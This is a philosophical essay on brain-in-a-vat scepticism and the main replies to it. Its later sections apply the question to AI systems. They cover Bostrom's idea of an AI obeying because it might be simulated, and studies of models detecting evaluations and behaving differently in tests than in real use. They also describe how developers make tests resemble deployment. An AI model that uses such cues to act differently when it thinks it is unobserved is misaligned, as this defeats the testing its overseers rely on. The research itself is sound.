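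My belief that I am not a brain in a vat is safe however I formed it, even if I took it from an astrologer. Alspector-Kelly calls it "vacuously" safe, and most people would say that someone who relies on an astrologer for this belief does not know that it is true. The belief would also stop being safe if convincing vats became common, even for people who had never been near one. A civilisation intelligent enough to build such vats might therefore know less about its own situation than we do.

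The same puzzle arises in everyday cases. If you remember parking your car in bay 3b half an hour ago, you would normally say that you know it is there. If it is there, nobody has stolen it. But many people hesitate to say they know that nobody has stolen it, because cars do get stolen and they haven't checked on this one. Defenders of safety reply that whether you know depends on how likely a thief was to take that car. This reply does not seem to change people's minds, since the driver has no idea how likely that was. So an answer to the sceptic that worked only for outlandish stories would miss part of the problem.

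Another objection is that the brain reasons as carefully as the woman from the same experiences and seems just as reasonable, although nearly all its beliefs are false. Reliabilists can answer that their theory is about knowledge, which is different from being reasonable.

People are bothered most by the fact that reliabilism offers only conditional comfort. If my senses are reliable, I know a great deal, but that leaves open whether they are reliable. I could test each sense against the others and record their successes, but a brain in a vat would end up with the same record. Suppose a driver reads her fuel gauge every morning, takes the reading to be the amount of fuel in the tank, and concludes from the perfect match that the gauge is accurate. Her reasoning is faulty even if the gauge is accurate, and reliabilists find it hard to explain why without also condemning our trust in our senses.

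A superintelligence could help with the empirical questions by finding out when human memory and eyesight fail, and by how much. But these findings would also come from observation, so they would depend on observation being reliable.

### Changing standards for "know"

A field may be flat enough for a picnic but not for a game of bowls. Contextualists think "know" works rather like "flat", so the evidence someone needs to count as "knowing" depends on the conversation.

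DeRose combined this idea with Nozick's condition. In an ordinary conversation the standards are low, so I count as knowing that I have hands and that I am not a brain in a vat. When a sceptic says that I do not know I am not a brain in a vat, she tends to raise the standards so that only beliefs that pass Nozick's test count as knowledge. My belief about the vat cannot pass it, so premise 1 and her conclusion become true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* explains, contextualists therefore deny that the apparently conflicting claims really conflict, so the sceptic's conclusion can be true without contradicting my ordinary claim to know that I have hands.

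DeRose keeps the entailment principle at every standard and so avoids the abominable conjunction. He also explains why the sceptical argument is convincing when someone presents it but seems irrelevant an hour later, which few other replies do.

According to Roeber, the philosopher Kent Bach objects that contextualism does not address "full-blooded" scepticism. The sceptic claims that our evidence is not good enough even by everyday standards, not merely that it is false in some conversations to say "she knows that she has hands". The argument from equal evidence is even harder for contextualists to answer, because one can state it without the word "know".

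To develop contextualism further, philosophers would want a great deal of evidence about how people use "know", "certain" and "possible". A system with access to millions of conversations could test whether the standards for using these words shift as DeRose says. But the sceptic could accept all its findings and reply that people have always used "know" too generously.

### What a brain in a vat could mean by "vat"

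In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false whenever anyone who has always been in a vat thinks it. He began with an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a line resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection with him. Putnam thought that words also need some such connection to the things they are about. His argument goes roughly like this:

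1. A brain that has always been in a vat has never had anything to do with real vats. Its word "vat" refers, if it refers to anything, to whatever in the computer gives it experiences as of vats.
2. The brain is not inside one of those things. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false.
3. If I am not a brain in a vat, the thought is false when I think it as well.
4. So either way, "I am a brain in a vat" is false when I think it.

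That would make premise 1 of the sceptic's argument false, since I could know by reflection that I am not a brain in a vat.

The argument does not work for someone whose brain was put in a vat recently. If surgeons put my brain in a vat last night, I learned the word "vat" from real vats, so my thought that I am in one would be true. The sceptic can switch to this story, but it supports a weaker scepticism, because a brain that spent forty years outside a vat still has plenty of true beliefs about where it was born and what is in the oceans.

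Another common objection is that if the reference of my words depends on where I am, then I don't know what they mean unless I already know where I am. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that this does not follow. But a thinker who accepts Putnam's argument may still feel that it only stops her from stating her worry. Nagel (1986) replied that instead of saying "Perhaps I am a brain in a vat", he would have to say that perhaps he could not even think the truth about what he was.

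Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, describes the scenario in words that a brain in a vat could use of itself. He defines "envatted" as having a mind that receives its inputs from, and sends its outputs to, a computer simulation of a world. He thinks the meanings of the words in this definition do not depend on the thinker's surroundings in the way that the meanings of "brain" and "water" do. A brain that has always been in a vat could therefore think truly that it was envatted. He calls Putnam's reasoning "ultimately a red herring".

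Putnam's reply came from new work on how names and words for natural substances get their meaning, and sceptics had not anticipated it. Taking the reply further would require a general theory of which words have meanings that do not depend on the speaker's surroundings. If every word's meaning depended on them, the sceptic could not restate her story as Chalmers suggests. Nobody has such a theory yet, but it does not seem out of reach for human philosophers, and still less so for more capable ones.

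### If a simulated world is real

Chalmers's own reply is more radical. He cannot rule out that he has always been in a computer simulation, which he calls a matrix, after the film. But he thinks that even if he has, he still has hands. The sceptic supports premise 2 by saying that a person with hands cannot be in a vat, and Chalmers denies this for somebody who has been in one all her life. (The sceptic may insist that her brain in a vat is "handless", but then a lifelong matrix is not an example of what she describes.)

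He argues that the matrix hypothesis amounts to three claims about the nature of reality:

- Physical processes are made of computations, at a level below that of particles.
- Our minds are outside physical space and time, but interact with the things in it.
- Beings outside physical space and time created it.

None of these implies that there are no tables. Some physicists have taken the first seriously, Descartes believed something like the second, and many religious people believe the third. If physicists announced tomorrow that electrons were patterns of bits, we would conclude that tables were made of bits, not that tables didn't exist. Chalmers says we should react the same way if we learned that we had always been in a matrix.

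An obvious objection is that a simulation is not the real thing, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could turn out to be what underlies it, as long as it is connected to our experiences in the right way. It does not matter what carries out the computation or whether somebody designed it as a simulation. On this view, people inside a simulated storm do get wet, in the only sense of "wet" they have ever had.

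The result depends on the details of the scenario, and Chalmers goes through a number of them.

| Scenario | Beliefs that are mostly true | Beliefs that are mostly false |
|---|---|---|
| I have always been in a simulation of a whole world | Nearly all everyday beliefs | A few about what things are ultimately made of |
| The simulation and I began recently, with my memories already in place | Beliefs about the present | Beliefs about the past |
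| Someone connected me yesterday | Beliefs about my earlier life and the world in general | Beliefs about my present surroundings |
| The simulation covers only my neighbourhood | Beliefs about things nearby | Beliefs about distant places |
| My experiences have no cause, and are orderly by an enormous coincidence | Almost none about the external world | Almost all about the external world |

If someone connected him to a simulation yesterday and he now seems to be in a Las Vegas casino, he is wrong to think he is there, because he learned to think about Las Vegas by living in a world that contains the real city. If he has always been in the simulation, his "Las Vegas" refers to the simulated city, and he may well be there. The last scenario is the only clear case in which almost all of his beliefs about the external world would be false. He thinks that scenario is extraordinarily unlikely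 but does not claim to rule it out.

This answers both forms of the sceptical argument, as long as the sceptic considers only brains that have spent their whole lives in vats, connected to a simulation of a whole world. My evidence may not favour the ordinary world over such a vat, but I have hands in either case. Chalmers adds that he has argued only that the beliefs of someone in a matrix would be true, though he is inclined to think they would also be knowledge.

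The weakest point is probably the idea that the three claims cover everything the sceptic had in mind. Someone might accept that her hands were made of bits, but be much more disturbed to learn that her friends had no minds. Chalmers leaves open whether purely simulated people are conscious. Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that on some views of consciousness, such as the view that it is present throughout matter, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat.

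Better metaphysics or a theory of consciousness could lead to progress here. Neither would let Chalmers find out whether he is in a matrix, but that question is less urgent for him than the sceptic supposed.

### What thought requires

*Kant Meets Cyberpunk* connects simulated worlds with Kant's transcendental idealism, on which the spatial properties of objects depend on our minds and science cannot discover what things are fundamentally like. Kant also had an argument that was meant to refute the sceptic directly. A transcendental argument starts from something that even the sceptic accepts, such as that she has experiences, and tries to show that this would be impossible unless the thing she doubts were true. Kant's argument, from the 1787 edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, goes roughly as follows:

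1. I am aware that my experiences happen in a certain order in time.
2. I could not be aware of this without perceiving something that lasts while they change.
3. Nothing within my experience lasts in this way, because experiences come and go.
4. So I perceive something lasting outside me.

This would show that premise 1 of the sceptic's argument is false, at least when her hypothesis is that nothing exists outside the mind.

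Stroud (1968), in *Transcendental Arguments*, raised an objection that most philosophers have found convincing. Whenever someone claims that thought or experience requires some fact about the world, the sceptic can reply that it requires only that we *believe* in this fact. For example, perhaps nobody could order her experiences without believing in lasting objects, but a brain in a vat would believe in them too.

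Stroud argued that these arguments usually need a verification principle to get from the belief to the fact. This principle says that a thought makes sense only if we could find out whether it is true. But anyone entitled to the principle doesn't need a transcendental argument. If, as the sceptic says, nobody could ever find out whether we are in a vat, the principle directly implies that her hypothesis makes no sense. The principle is also implausible, since it seems to make sense to wonder about things that have left no trace. *Transcendental arguments and Stroud's dilemma* describes two alternatives to relying on the principle. One is to accept Kant's idealism, so that the argument only has to establish facts about the world as it appears to us. The other is to settle for a modest conclusion about what we must believe.

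A modest argument still has some value. If nobody can think without believing in an external world, then the sceptic believes in it too, and it becomes unclear what she is recommending, although the belief could be unavoidable and still be false.

Some philosophers still defend ambitious transcendental arguments. Schüz, in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, aims to challenge the consensus that Stroud established, and *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty* defends the view that Kant's argument establishes truths about the world. If sheer reasoning power could help any reply to the sceptic, it would be this one, because its success depends on whether one can derive a fact about the world from the mere existence of thought.

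Even a successful transcendental argument could show at most that something exists outside the mind, unless one adds, with Chalmers, that the hands the brain in a vat seems to have are real hands. Like any proof from how things seem, the argument would also have to hold for that brain, and the lasting things outside it are a vat and a computer. Showing that something exists outside the mind would still refute the sceptic who thinks she may be alone in the universe, which nobody has yet done.

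### Hinges and dissolved problems

In his late notes, published after his death as *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compared certain commitments to the hinges of a door. Hinges must stay in place for the door to turn, and some commitments must stay fixed for us to investigate anything else. His examples include that the Earth has existed for a long time and that one has two hands. He asked why anyone should look to test whether she has hands, when she might just as well be testing her eyes. No evidence we could give that we have hands is more certain than the fact that we have them.

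Hinges seem to threaten the entailment principle, as the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Duncan Pritchard's *Epistemic Angst* points out. I know that Napoleon died in 1821, which entails that the Earth existed then. But if the age of the Earth is a hinge, and nobody can have evidence for hinges, it seems that I cannot come to know that the Earth existed in 1821 by inferring it from the date of Napoleon's death.

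Pritchard tries to keep both the hinges and the principle. He holds that a hinge commitment is a positive attitude but not a belief (Zhang 2018, *Closure, deduction and hinge commitments*). The entailment principle is about knowledge, and Pritchard's version is about beliefs that people form by deduction. I cannot form a belief in this way that I am not a brain in a vat, so the principle does not apply to that commitment. I do not know that I am not in a vat, but this does not show that I fail to know I have hands.

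Hinges look more like beliefs than Pritchard allows. If someone asked whether the Earth existed before I was born, I would say "yes", and I act accordingly. If my experience suddenly became chaotic, with rooms that changed whenever I turned my back, I would probably begin to doubt that I was in touch with the world, which is how beliefs respond to evidence. Philosophers also disagree about what Wittgenstein meant. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard survey readings of *On Certainty* by at least eight people, some of whom think that hinges are not even the kind of thing that can be true or false.

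Pritchard does not think hinges answer the argument from equal evidence, so he adds a second theory, epistemological disjunctivism. When the woman sees her hand, her reason for believing in it is that she sees that it is there. The brain cannot have this reason, because it doesn't see anything. So their evidence differs although their experiences match. Michael Williams says something similar. Critics have complained that Pritchard's two theories have little to do with each other.

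Rodrigues (2019), in *Some Concerns Regarding Pritchard's approach to Hinge Commitments*, describes the combination as an "undercutting" treatment of what only appear to be paradoxes. Pritchard wants to dissolve the problem by showing that the question depends on an assumption we have no reason to accept, rather than solve it by answering the question as it stands. Suppose a child asks what time it is on the sun. This sounds like asking what time it is in Tokyo, but clock time depends on where the sun is in the sky. Once the child understands this, she no longer expects an answer.

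The suspect assumption behind the sceptic's question is that we can evaluate all our beliefs at once. Pritchard, like Wittgenstein, thinks that evaluation is always local, because we must hold some beliefs fixed while we evaluate the rest. Whether this dissolves the problem depends on whether the assumption is optional, and Stroud thought it came from ordinary ideas about knowledge. Pritchard accepts that some unease remains, and compares it to the vertigo of someone high up who knows she is safe. The comparison assumes that we are safe, which the sceptic would not grant.

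Clever people are good at noticing when everyone has been making an unnecessary assumption, and a mind with a very different education might notice assumptions that we never state. It would have to be careful, though, because it could also lose interest in a question that had an answer.

### But which case am I in?

The replies have changed what the sceptic can claim. Since Dretske, she has had to defend the entailment principle as well as the vat scenario. Putnam forced her to choose between a recently envatted brain, which still knows a good deal, and a carefully worded description of a lifelong one. Chalmers then gave her reason to worry that most of a lifelong envatted brain's beliefs would be true. She can still appeal to a brain envatted last night, or to experiences that are orderly by pure chance, but the first threatens fewer beliefs and the second is wildly improbable.

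Several of the replies leave a similar question unanswered. Moore, Nozick, the reliabilists and the disjunctivists all say that the woman knows she has hands and the brain does not. Someone could accept this and still ask which of the two she is. A contextualist can tell her only that she counts as knowing the answer by everyday standards.

The claim that the question is empty because nothing she could ever experience would answer it relies on the verification principle. The surgeon who put her in the vat could answer it easily. The answer can also matter a great deal, because if she is in a vat, somebody might disconnect her tomorrow.

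The question is real but ambiguous. Taken at face value, it has a simple answer, because the woman can correctly say "I am the one with hands". If a reliabilist or a disjunctivist is right about knowledge, she would also know it. Someone dissatisfied with this presumably wants an answer that the brain could not give in the same words with the same confidence. No thinker can have one, because the sceptic stipulated that the brain's mental life matches hers in every respect.

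Whether knowledge requires such an answer is a separate question, about what knowledge and evidence are. The correct conclusion is the same in both cases, so the woman and the brain could discuss the question and agree on it. This makes it a good question for a better reasoner.

### Could there be a decisive argument?

The failure of so many replies to scepticism is weaker evidence than it seems that none will succeed. *Stroud's Proposal for Removing the Threat of Skepticism* lists eight philosophers, from Kant and Moore to Davidson and Sosa, whose strategies Stroud examined, and in each case he explained why the strategy could not work.

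If people do know that they have hands, the sceptical argument must contain a mistake, whether or not anyone has found it. Since the conclusion follows from the argument's two premises, at least one of them must be false.

The replies also depended on new tools. Nozick used an analysis of "if it were false, I would not believe it" that logicians had worked out only in the previous fifteen years or so. Putnam drew on the theories of meaning of the 1970s, and nobody could have proposed Chalmers's account of simulated hands before the age of computers. Philosophers have been using these tools against the sceptical argument for about the length of one career, although the argument itself may be centuries old. Many intelligent people had also overlooked Gettier's counterexamples to the old theory of knowledge, which took only three pages to present.

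If I could prove from shared premises that I have hands, the brain could use the same proof, so a decisive argument would have to take another form. It could be a clear counterexample to the entailment principle that avoided the problem of the longer statement, or a demonstration that evidence must include more than experience. It might also show that the sceptic contradicts herself, for example because she could have no reason to accept her own premises if her conclusion were true. People have long tried versions of this last argument, and the sceptic usually replies that she is only borrowing the premises from us. A superintelligence might find a version that this reply does not block.

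The argument from equal evidence may need a separate answer, which is why Pritchard ended up with two theories. That is one reason to be less hopeful than this history suggests.

The other difficulty is that nobody can say in advance what would make an argument decisive. Landesman thinks a successful argument has existed since 1939. If he is right, people lacked the ability to recognise that it was good enough, and a cleverer argument might be received the same way.

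## An AI system's own evidence of an outside world

An AI system has some reasons for doubt that no human has ever had. Humans have to imagine being a brain in a vat, but developers do much of what the sceptic describes to AI systems every day. They run thousands of copies of one program at once. They can stop a copy halfway through a task and restart it a month later, or send it messages from users who do not exist.

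The obvious example is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from enormous amounts of text and then writes replies to its users. Someone can fool a language model about who is writing to it just by typing, whereas fooling a human brain in a vat would mean supplying the right signals to about a million nerve fibres from each eye and changing them whenever the brain tried to turn its head.

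The same model has much better evidence about the world in general. Its training text comes from millions of people, who describe the same cities, wars and chemical reactions from different points of view, and inventing all of that without contradictions would be a huge job. So the model resembles the person in Chalmers's example who was connected to a simulation yesterday. Most of what it has learned about the world is true, but it can easily be wrong about what is happening now.

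### Why an AI might think it was in a simulation

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggests that an advanced AI might apply the simulation argument to itself. A new superintelligence still running on a few computers would take much less computing power to simulate than one that had spread across a galaxy. Older civilisations might therefore simulate a great many new superintelligences, and a new superintelligence that knew this might well suspect that it was one of them.

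An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might behave in whatever way it expects the simulators to reward. Bostrom calls this "anthropic capture". ("Anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's place among observers, not to the company that makes Claude.) Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 90 per cent to being in a simulation whose makers reward obedience. It values that reward at 10 units, and what it could gain by disobeying in the real world at 50. The expected value of obeying is 0.9 × 10, or 9 units, and that of disobeying is 0.1 × 50, or 5. The AI therefore obeys, even if there is no simulation.

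This would be a fragile way to control an AI, because the AI would have to guess what the simulators want, and they might want one bold enough to break the rules.

The AI's doubt depends on a good deal of knowledge, as does that of the maintenance man who dusts brains in vats. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* stresses that the argument needs empirical premises about future technology, and that its conclusion goes beyond saying we cannot be certain.

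### Telling a test from real use

AI systems face a more ordinary version of this question. Developers test them before release, for example to see whether they will deceive a user or misuse a password. A system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users, so researchers have begun to measure how well systems can detect tests. Here, saying that a model "recognises" a test means only that its answers or internal states differ between tests and real use.

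*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early sign of a model suspecting that it was being tested. During a retrieval task, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated that somebody had inserted part of the material "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The paper also summarises the first benchmark of whether models can recognise tests, which Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to say which were which.

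The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best results in Needham's study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model works as an agent.

Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and tried 12 models on it. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five closed questions about it, such as whether the conversation seemed to have a real purpose. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for the weakest models to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

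The models in this experiment read finished conversations after being prompted to consider whether they were tests, whereas a model in the middle of a task would have to raise that possibility itself. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The models also responded to features unrelated to testing. All of them rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores.

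Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied what models write unprompted, in work that OpenAI drew on in late 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared six models' reasoning in a test of whether models respect warnings with their reasoning in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases from real use.

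These models are between about 2.4 and 18 times as likely to write that they are in a test when they are in one as when they are in real use. Such a remark is useful evidence, but it can easily mislead. If only one situation in a thousand is a test, even a ratio of 18 raises the probability of a test to just under 2 per cent, so about 98 per cent of the remarks will be wrong. To judge its own position well, a model would need to know how common tests are as well as what they look like.

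The models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better when they think somebody is watching. The likely reason is that many of them misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match tests to real cases. Still, the result illustrates the weakness of anthropic capture, which is that a system can be right that it is in a test but wrong about what the testers want.

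Models may also recognise tests without writing that they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 200 prompts from tests and 200 from real conversations. A simple classifier using only a model's internal activity could tell them apart, whatever the model's size or design. The difference it detected could partly be one of style or subject.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports a related figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. (A system card is a document about a model's abilities and safety that its developer publishes.) An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through transcripts of an automated audit. In 43 per cent of them, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were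 36, 35 and 32 per cent. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of such awareness than in the previous Astra.

The 43 per cent does not measure how well Mythos can tell tests from real use, because every transcript in the audit came from a test. A model that took everything for a test would score higher. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

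### When the test copies real use

As with the vat whose computer is bad at shadows, greater intelligence helps a model recognise these tests as long as they have flaws to find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent responses from their tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

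Developers can respond by removing the flaws. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI used on its GPT-5 models. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. The user would never read this reply, and a different model had written the earlier ones.

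The new model has a record of a conversation in which it took no part. This puts it in much the same position as someone in Bertrand Russell's hypothetical world, which began five minutes ago with everybody's memories already in place. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of taking the conversation for a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

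A conversation in which the model uses tools is harder to fake, because the model may do something the original model did not, such as open a different file. OpenAI has another language model make up the tool's response, based on a snapshot of the files and a record of what happened the first time. The model using the tools may notice if these responses contradict one another.

A system that suspects its computer is fake could also test it by asking for the factors of a large number and multiplying them to check the answer. Testers can get past this by attaching a real computer, but then the system is right to conclude that it has a computer to work with, even if everything else about its situation is fake.

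For a single reply, testers can give a language model exactly the text that a real user once sent. The model calculates the probability of each possible reply from the text it receives, so it gets the same probabilities in both cases. A far more intelligent model could not distinguish the two cases either, because its input would be identical. It could estimate how often such text comes from a test, but it could not tell whether it did this time.

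A system that recognises 95 per cent of tests is therefore not 95 per cent of the way to answering the sceptic. It recognises tests by their flaws, and the sceptic's vat has none. Researchers can measure its accuracy only because they have a record of which transcripts came from tests, and there is no such record of which thinkers are in vats. A system that correctly concludes it is in a test has also concluded that testers and their computers exist, which the external-world sceptic says it cannot know.

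A system that cannot tell a test from real use can still decide how to act. cheema quotes Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which encourages Claude to say when it suspects a test but to "behave as if the consequences may be real". This resembles the pragmatic response to scepticism, in that it gives Claude a reason to act as though the user exists but no evidence that the user does.

### What a text-trained system can mean

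A system can wonder whether its user is real only if it can think about users, and some researchers doubt that a language model can think about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that the symbols in an AI system need a connection to the world through the senses to mean anything. On this view, "red" has no meaning for a system that has never seen red. Critics have since argued that language models do not think, because thought requires senses and the models have none.

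In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) rejects the claim that thought requires senses. He starts from an eleventh-century thought experiment by the philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna says the man would know that he existed but would know nothing of his body or anything outside it. The man still has senses, though he is not using them, so Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or even mental images.

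We seem able to conceive of an AI system like this that proves theorems about prime numbers. Chalmers argues that we should accept it as possible unless we find a reason not to, and he looks for one in theories that tie thought to perception, the body or the surroundings. He finds these theories plausible for some thoughts but not all. Someone may need to have seen red to understand "red" fully, but it is hard to see why they would need to have seen anything to understand "two". He admits that his arguments are quick and that we could still discover a hidden link between thought and sensing.

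A pure thinker could think that it exists and that something causes its thoughts. It could therefore ask whether anything exists besides itself, which is close to the sceptic's question. It could not have a full concept of red, and it probably could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to him.

Language can provide the connection. Most people have never met Obama, but they can think about him because they learned the word "Obama", through other speakers, from people who have met him. Chalmers thinks that a thinking system whose only input was text could think about Obama in the same way. If an identical system ran on a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers was a different chemical, its word "water" would refer to that chemical instead. He argues that the lack of senses in today's language models doesn't show that they don't think, but he does not claim that they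 do.

If Chalmers is right, Putnam's argument about lifelong brains in vats does little to answer scepticism for a language model. The model learned the word "vat" from text written by people who have handled real vats, so it is more like a brain that surgeons put in a vat last night. It also cannot find out by reflection what its words refer to. If a program in a world without hands had happened to generate identical training text, the resulting model would write the same sentences containing the word "hands", but the word would not refer to hands.

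### Could a completely deceived mind think at all?

Other philosophers think that having beliefs requires far more contact with the world than Chalmers supposes, and some of them use this against the sceptic. This reply is associated especially with James Conant. Suppose a demon created Descartes a moment ago in an empty void and is giving him the impression of sitting by a fire. The sceptic says that Descartes has false beliefs about the fire. Those who give the reply say that he has no beliefs at all, because nothing about such an isolated being could make its states count as thoughts about fires, so he is not mistaken. Since I do have beliefs, they conclude, I am not in his position.

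The reply needs a theory of what makes a thought be about something. In Robert Brandom's social theory, to believe something is to take on a commitment that others can hold you to. If I say the soup contains no nuts, I have committed myself to its being safe for someone with a nut allergy, and you can ask how I know. Descartes in the void has nobody to answer to. In John McDowell's theory, a thinker must be able to perceive its surroundings and act on them, and an illusion is a failure of an ability that sometimes succeeds. Descartes in the void has no such ability. Neither theory requires a thinker to be a living thing, so an AI system could qualify.

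These theories have a strange consequence for one hope about advanced AI. Some people expect a superintelligence to give each of us a simulated world of our own, where everything happens as we wish. But one can argue as follows:

1. A being that is completely cut off from the world, and receives only made-up experiences, does not think.
2. Someone who lived permanently in a perfectly obliging simulation would end up in the same position. The simulated people would never hold her to anything she said, and she would never have to cope with surroundings that resisted her.
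3. So in the long run she would have no thoughts, and could not even enjoy the place.

One can also argue in the other direction that if it is obvious she would still be thinking, something must be wrong with this reply to the sceptic.

One could object that the simulation would be a real environment for her, as Chalmers says about a lifelong matrix. But if simulated surroundings are enough for thought, then perhaps the demon's imaginary fire is too, and Descartes has false beliefs after all. This defence of the simulated paradise is therefore hard to combine with the reply to the sceptic.

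Step 2 is weaker than it appears. A simulated world could contain doors that stick and people who argue back, and many people would choose such a world because a game that nobody can lose soon becomes dull. That world would offer much more to cope with than a void. McDowell also allows that a brain that once had a body might retain some capacity for thought through memory. The same might be true, at least for a while, of people who moved into a simulation, but not of anyone whose life began there.

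The theories are also open to doubt because they imply that two brains could be exactly alike inside although only one had a mind, which many people find incredible. Brandom and McDowell can answer that physical facts still settle which brain has a mind, provided we include facts about the brains' surroundings. Someone might also hold that a pain need not be about anything, in which case the woman in the simulation could still feel pain or pleasure after her thoughts had gone.

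If Conant's reply is right, a system that can ask whether it has always been completely deceived has not been, because otherwise it could not ask the question. But this reply does not help a system that learned its words from human beings and was recently placed in a test it cannot distinguish from real use. That system can ask whether its user exists, but none of the input it receives will settle the question.

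## Checking a solution offered by a more intelligent system

Suppose a system far more intelligent than any philosopher produces a forty-page argument that the entailment principle is false and that the sceptic is wrong to rely on it. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick also argued that the principle is false, and most philosophers were not convinced. The system's argument might be sound where theirs were not, but its less intelligent readers would have to decide whether to believe it.

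### How mathematicians check proofs

Mathematicians accept some results that are impractical to check by hand. In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no way of packing equal balls takes up less space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculation. After years of work, a team of referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so he and his colleagues rewrote the whole proof in a formal language that a program could check line by line, finishing in 2014.

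In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. The core of a program that checks proofs against these rules may be only a few hundred lines long, so people can read it and check that it works. The program checks a proof in the same way whether a person, a superintelligence or a demon wrote it.

A proof checker would not help much with scepticism, because the dispute is about whether the premises of the Argument from Ignorance are true. The program would confirm that the conclusion follows from them, which nobody disputes. A formal proof that the entailment principle is false would also need premises about knowledge. Readers would have to decide whether to accept those premises, and whether the symbol for "knows" meant what people mean by the word.

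A checker could still catch some mistakes. With one, Nozick might have found the inconsistency in his account of knowledge before he published it.

### No answer key

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety since its early days, thinks that people do not understand philosophical reasoning well enough to build it into a machine. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. At first he could think of only three ways for an AI to do so:

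- People solve the problems beforehand and program in the answers.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or from simulations of them.

Others later suggested a few more, such as halting technological progress while humans spend thousands or even millions of years on the philosophy, perhaps with help from AI.

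Nobody has solved metaphilosophy. Without a solution, developers could train a system to write arguments that philosophers like, but they would not know whether the arguments were good or merely persuasive. They could test the system on problems people understand, but it might still fail on whole classes of problems nobody has thought of yet. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may revise its answer at any time and never signals that it has finished, so people can't tell whether its current answer is correct.

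Dai also thinks AI might end up worse at philosophy, relative to its technical ability, than people are, because companies can sell technical ability more easily and so may put more effort into it. Another participant in the discussion suspected the opposite, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so AI may have more room to improve on us there than in technology. He admitted this was a fragile intuition.

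The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a different standard in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. (He works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself.) He sees philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when philosophers ask whether someone who reads a stopped clock knows the time. AI systems will face many choices that no human has faced, and will have to decide what counts as honest or manipulative in each. Carlsmith wants them to decide as humans would on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy because some questions, especially in ethics, may have no answer that every rational being would accept.

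Carlsmith separates the ability to extend concepts as humans would from the disposition to do so. He worries mainly about disposition, because a superintelligence would presumably know how humans would extend their concepts but might reason in some other way. He also thinks this disposition may be harder to check in philosophy than elsewhere. Researchers can test a forecaster on questions that will be answered next month, but they have no comparable test for a philosophical theory. Even if philosophers came to agree on a theory, they could all be wrong. He suggests training systems on the best human examples and using tools that reveal how a system reached its conclusion.

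Carlsmith does not discuss the sceptic, but one can apply his standard to the sceptic's argument. To say whether a woman who cannot rule out being a brain in a vat "knows" that she has hands, we must decide how to extend the concept of knowledge to a strange case. If that concept is a human creation, the correct answer may just be the one we would give on reflection. But whether she has hands does not depend on what anyone would say.

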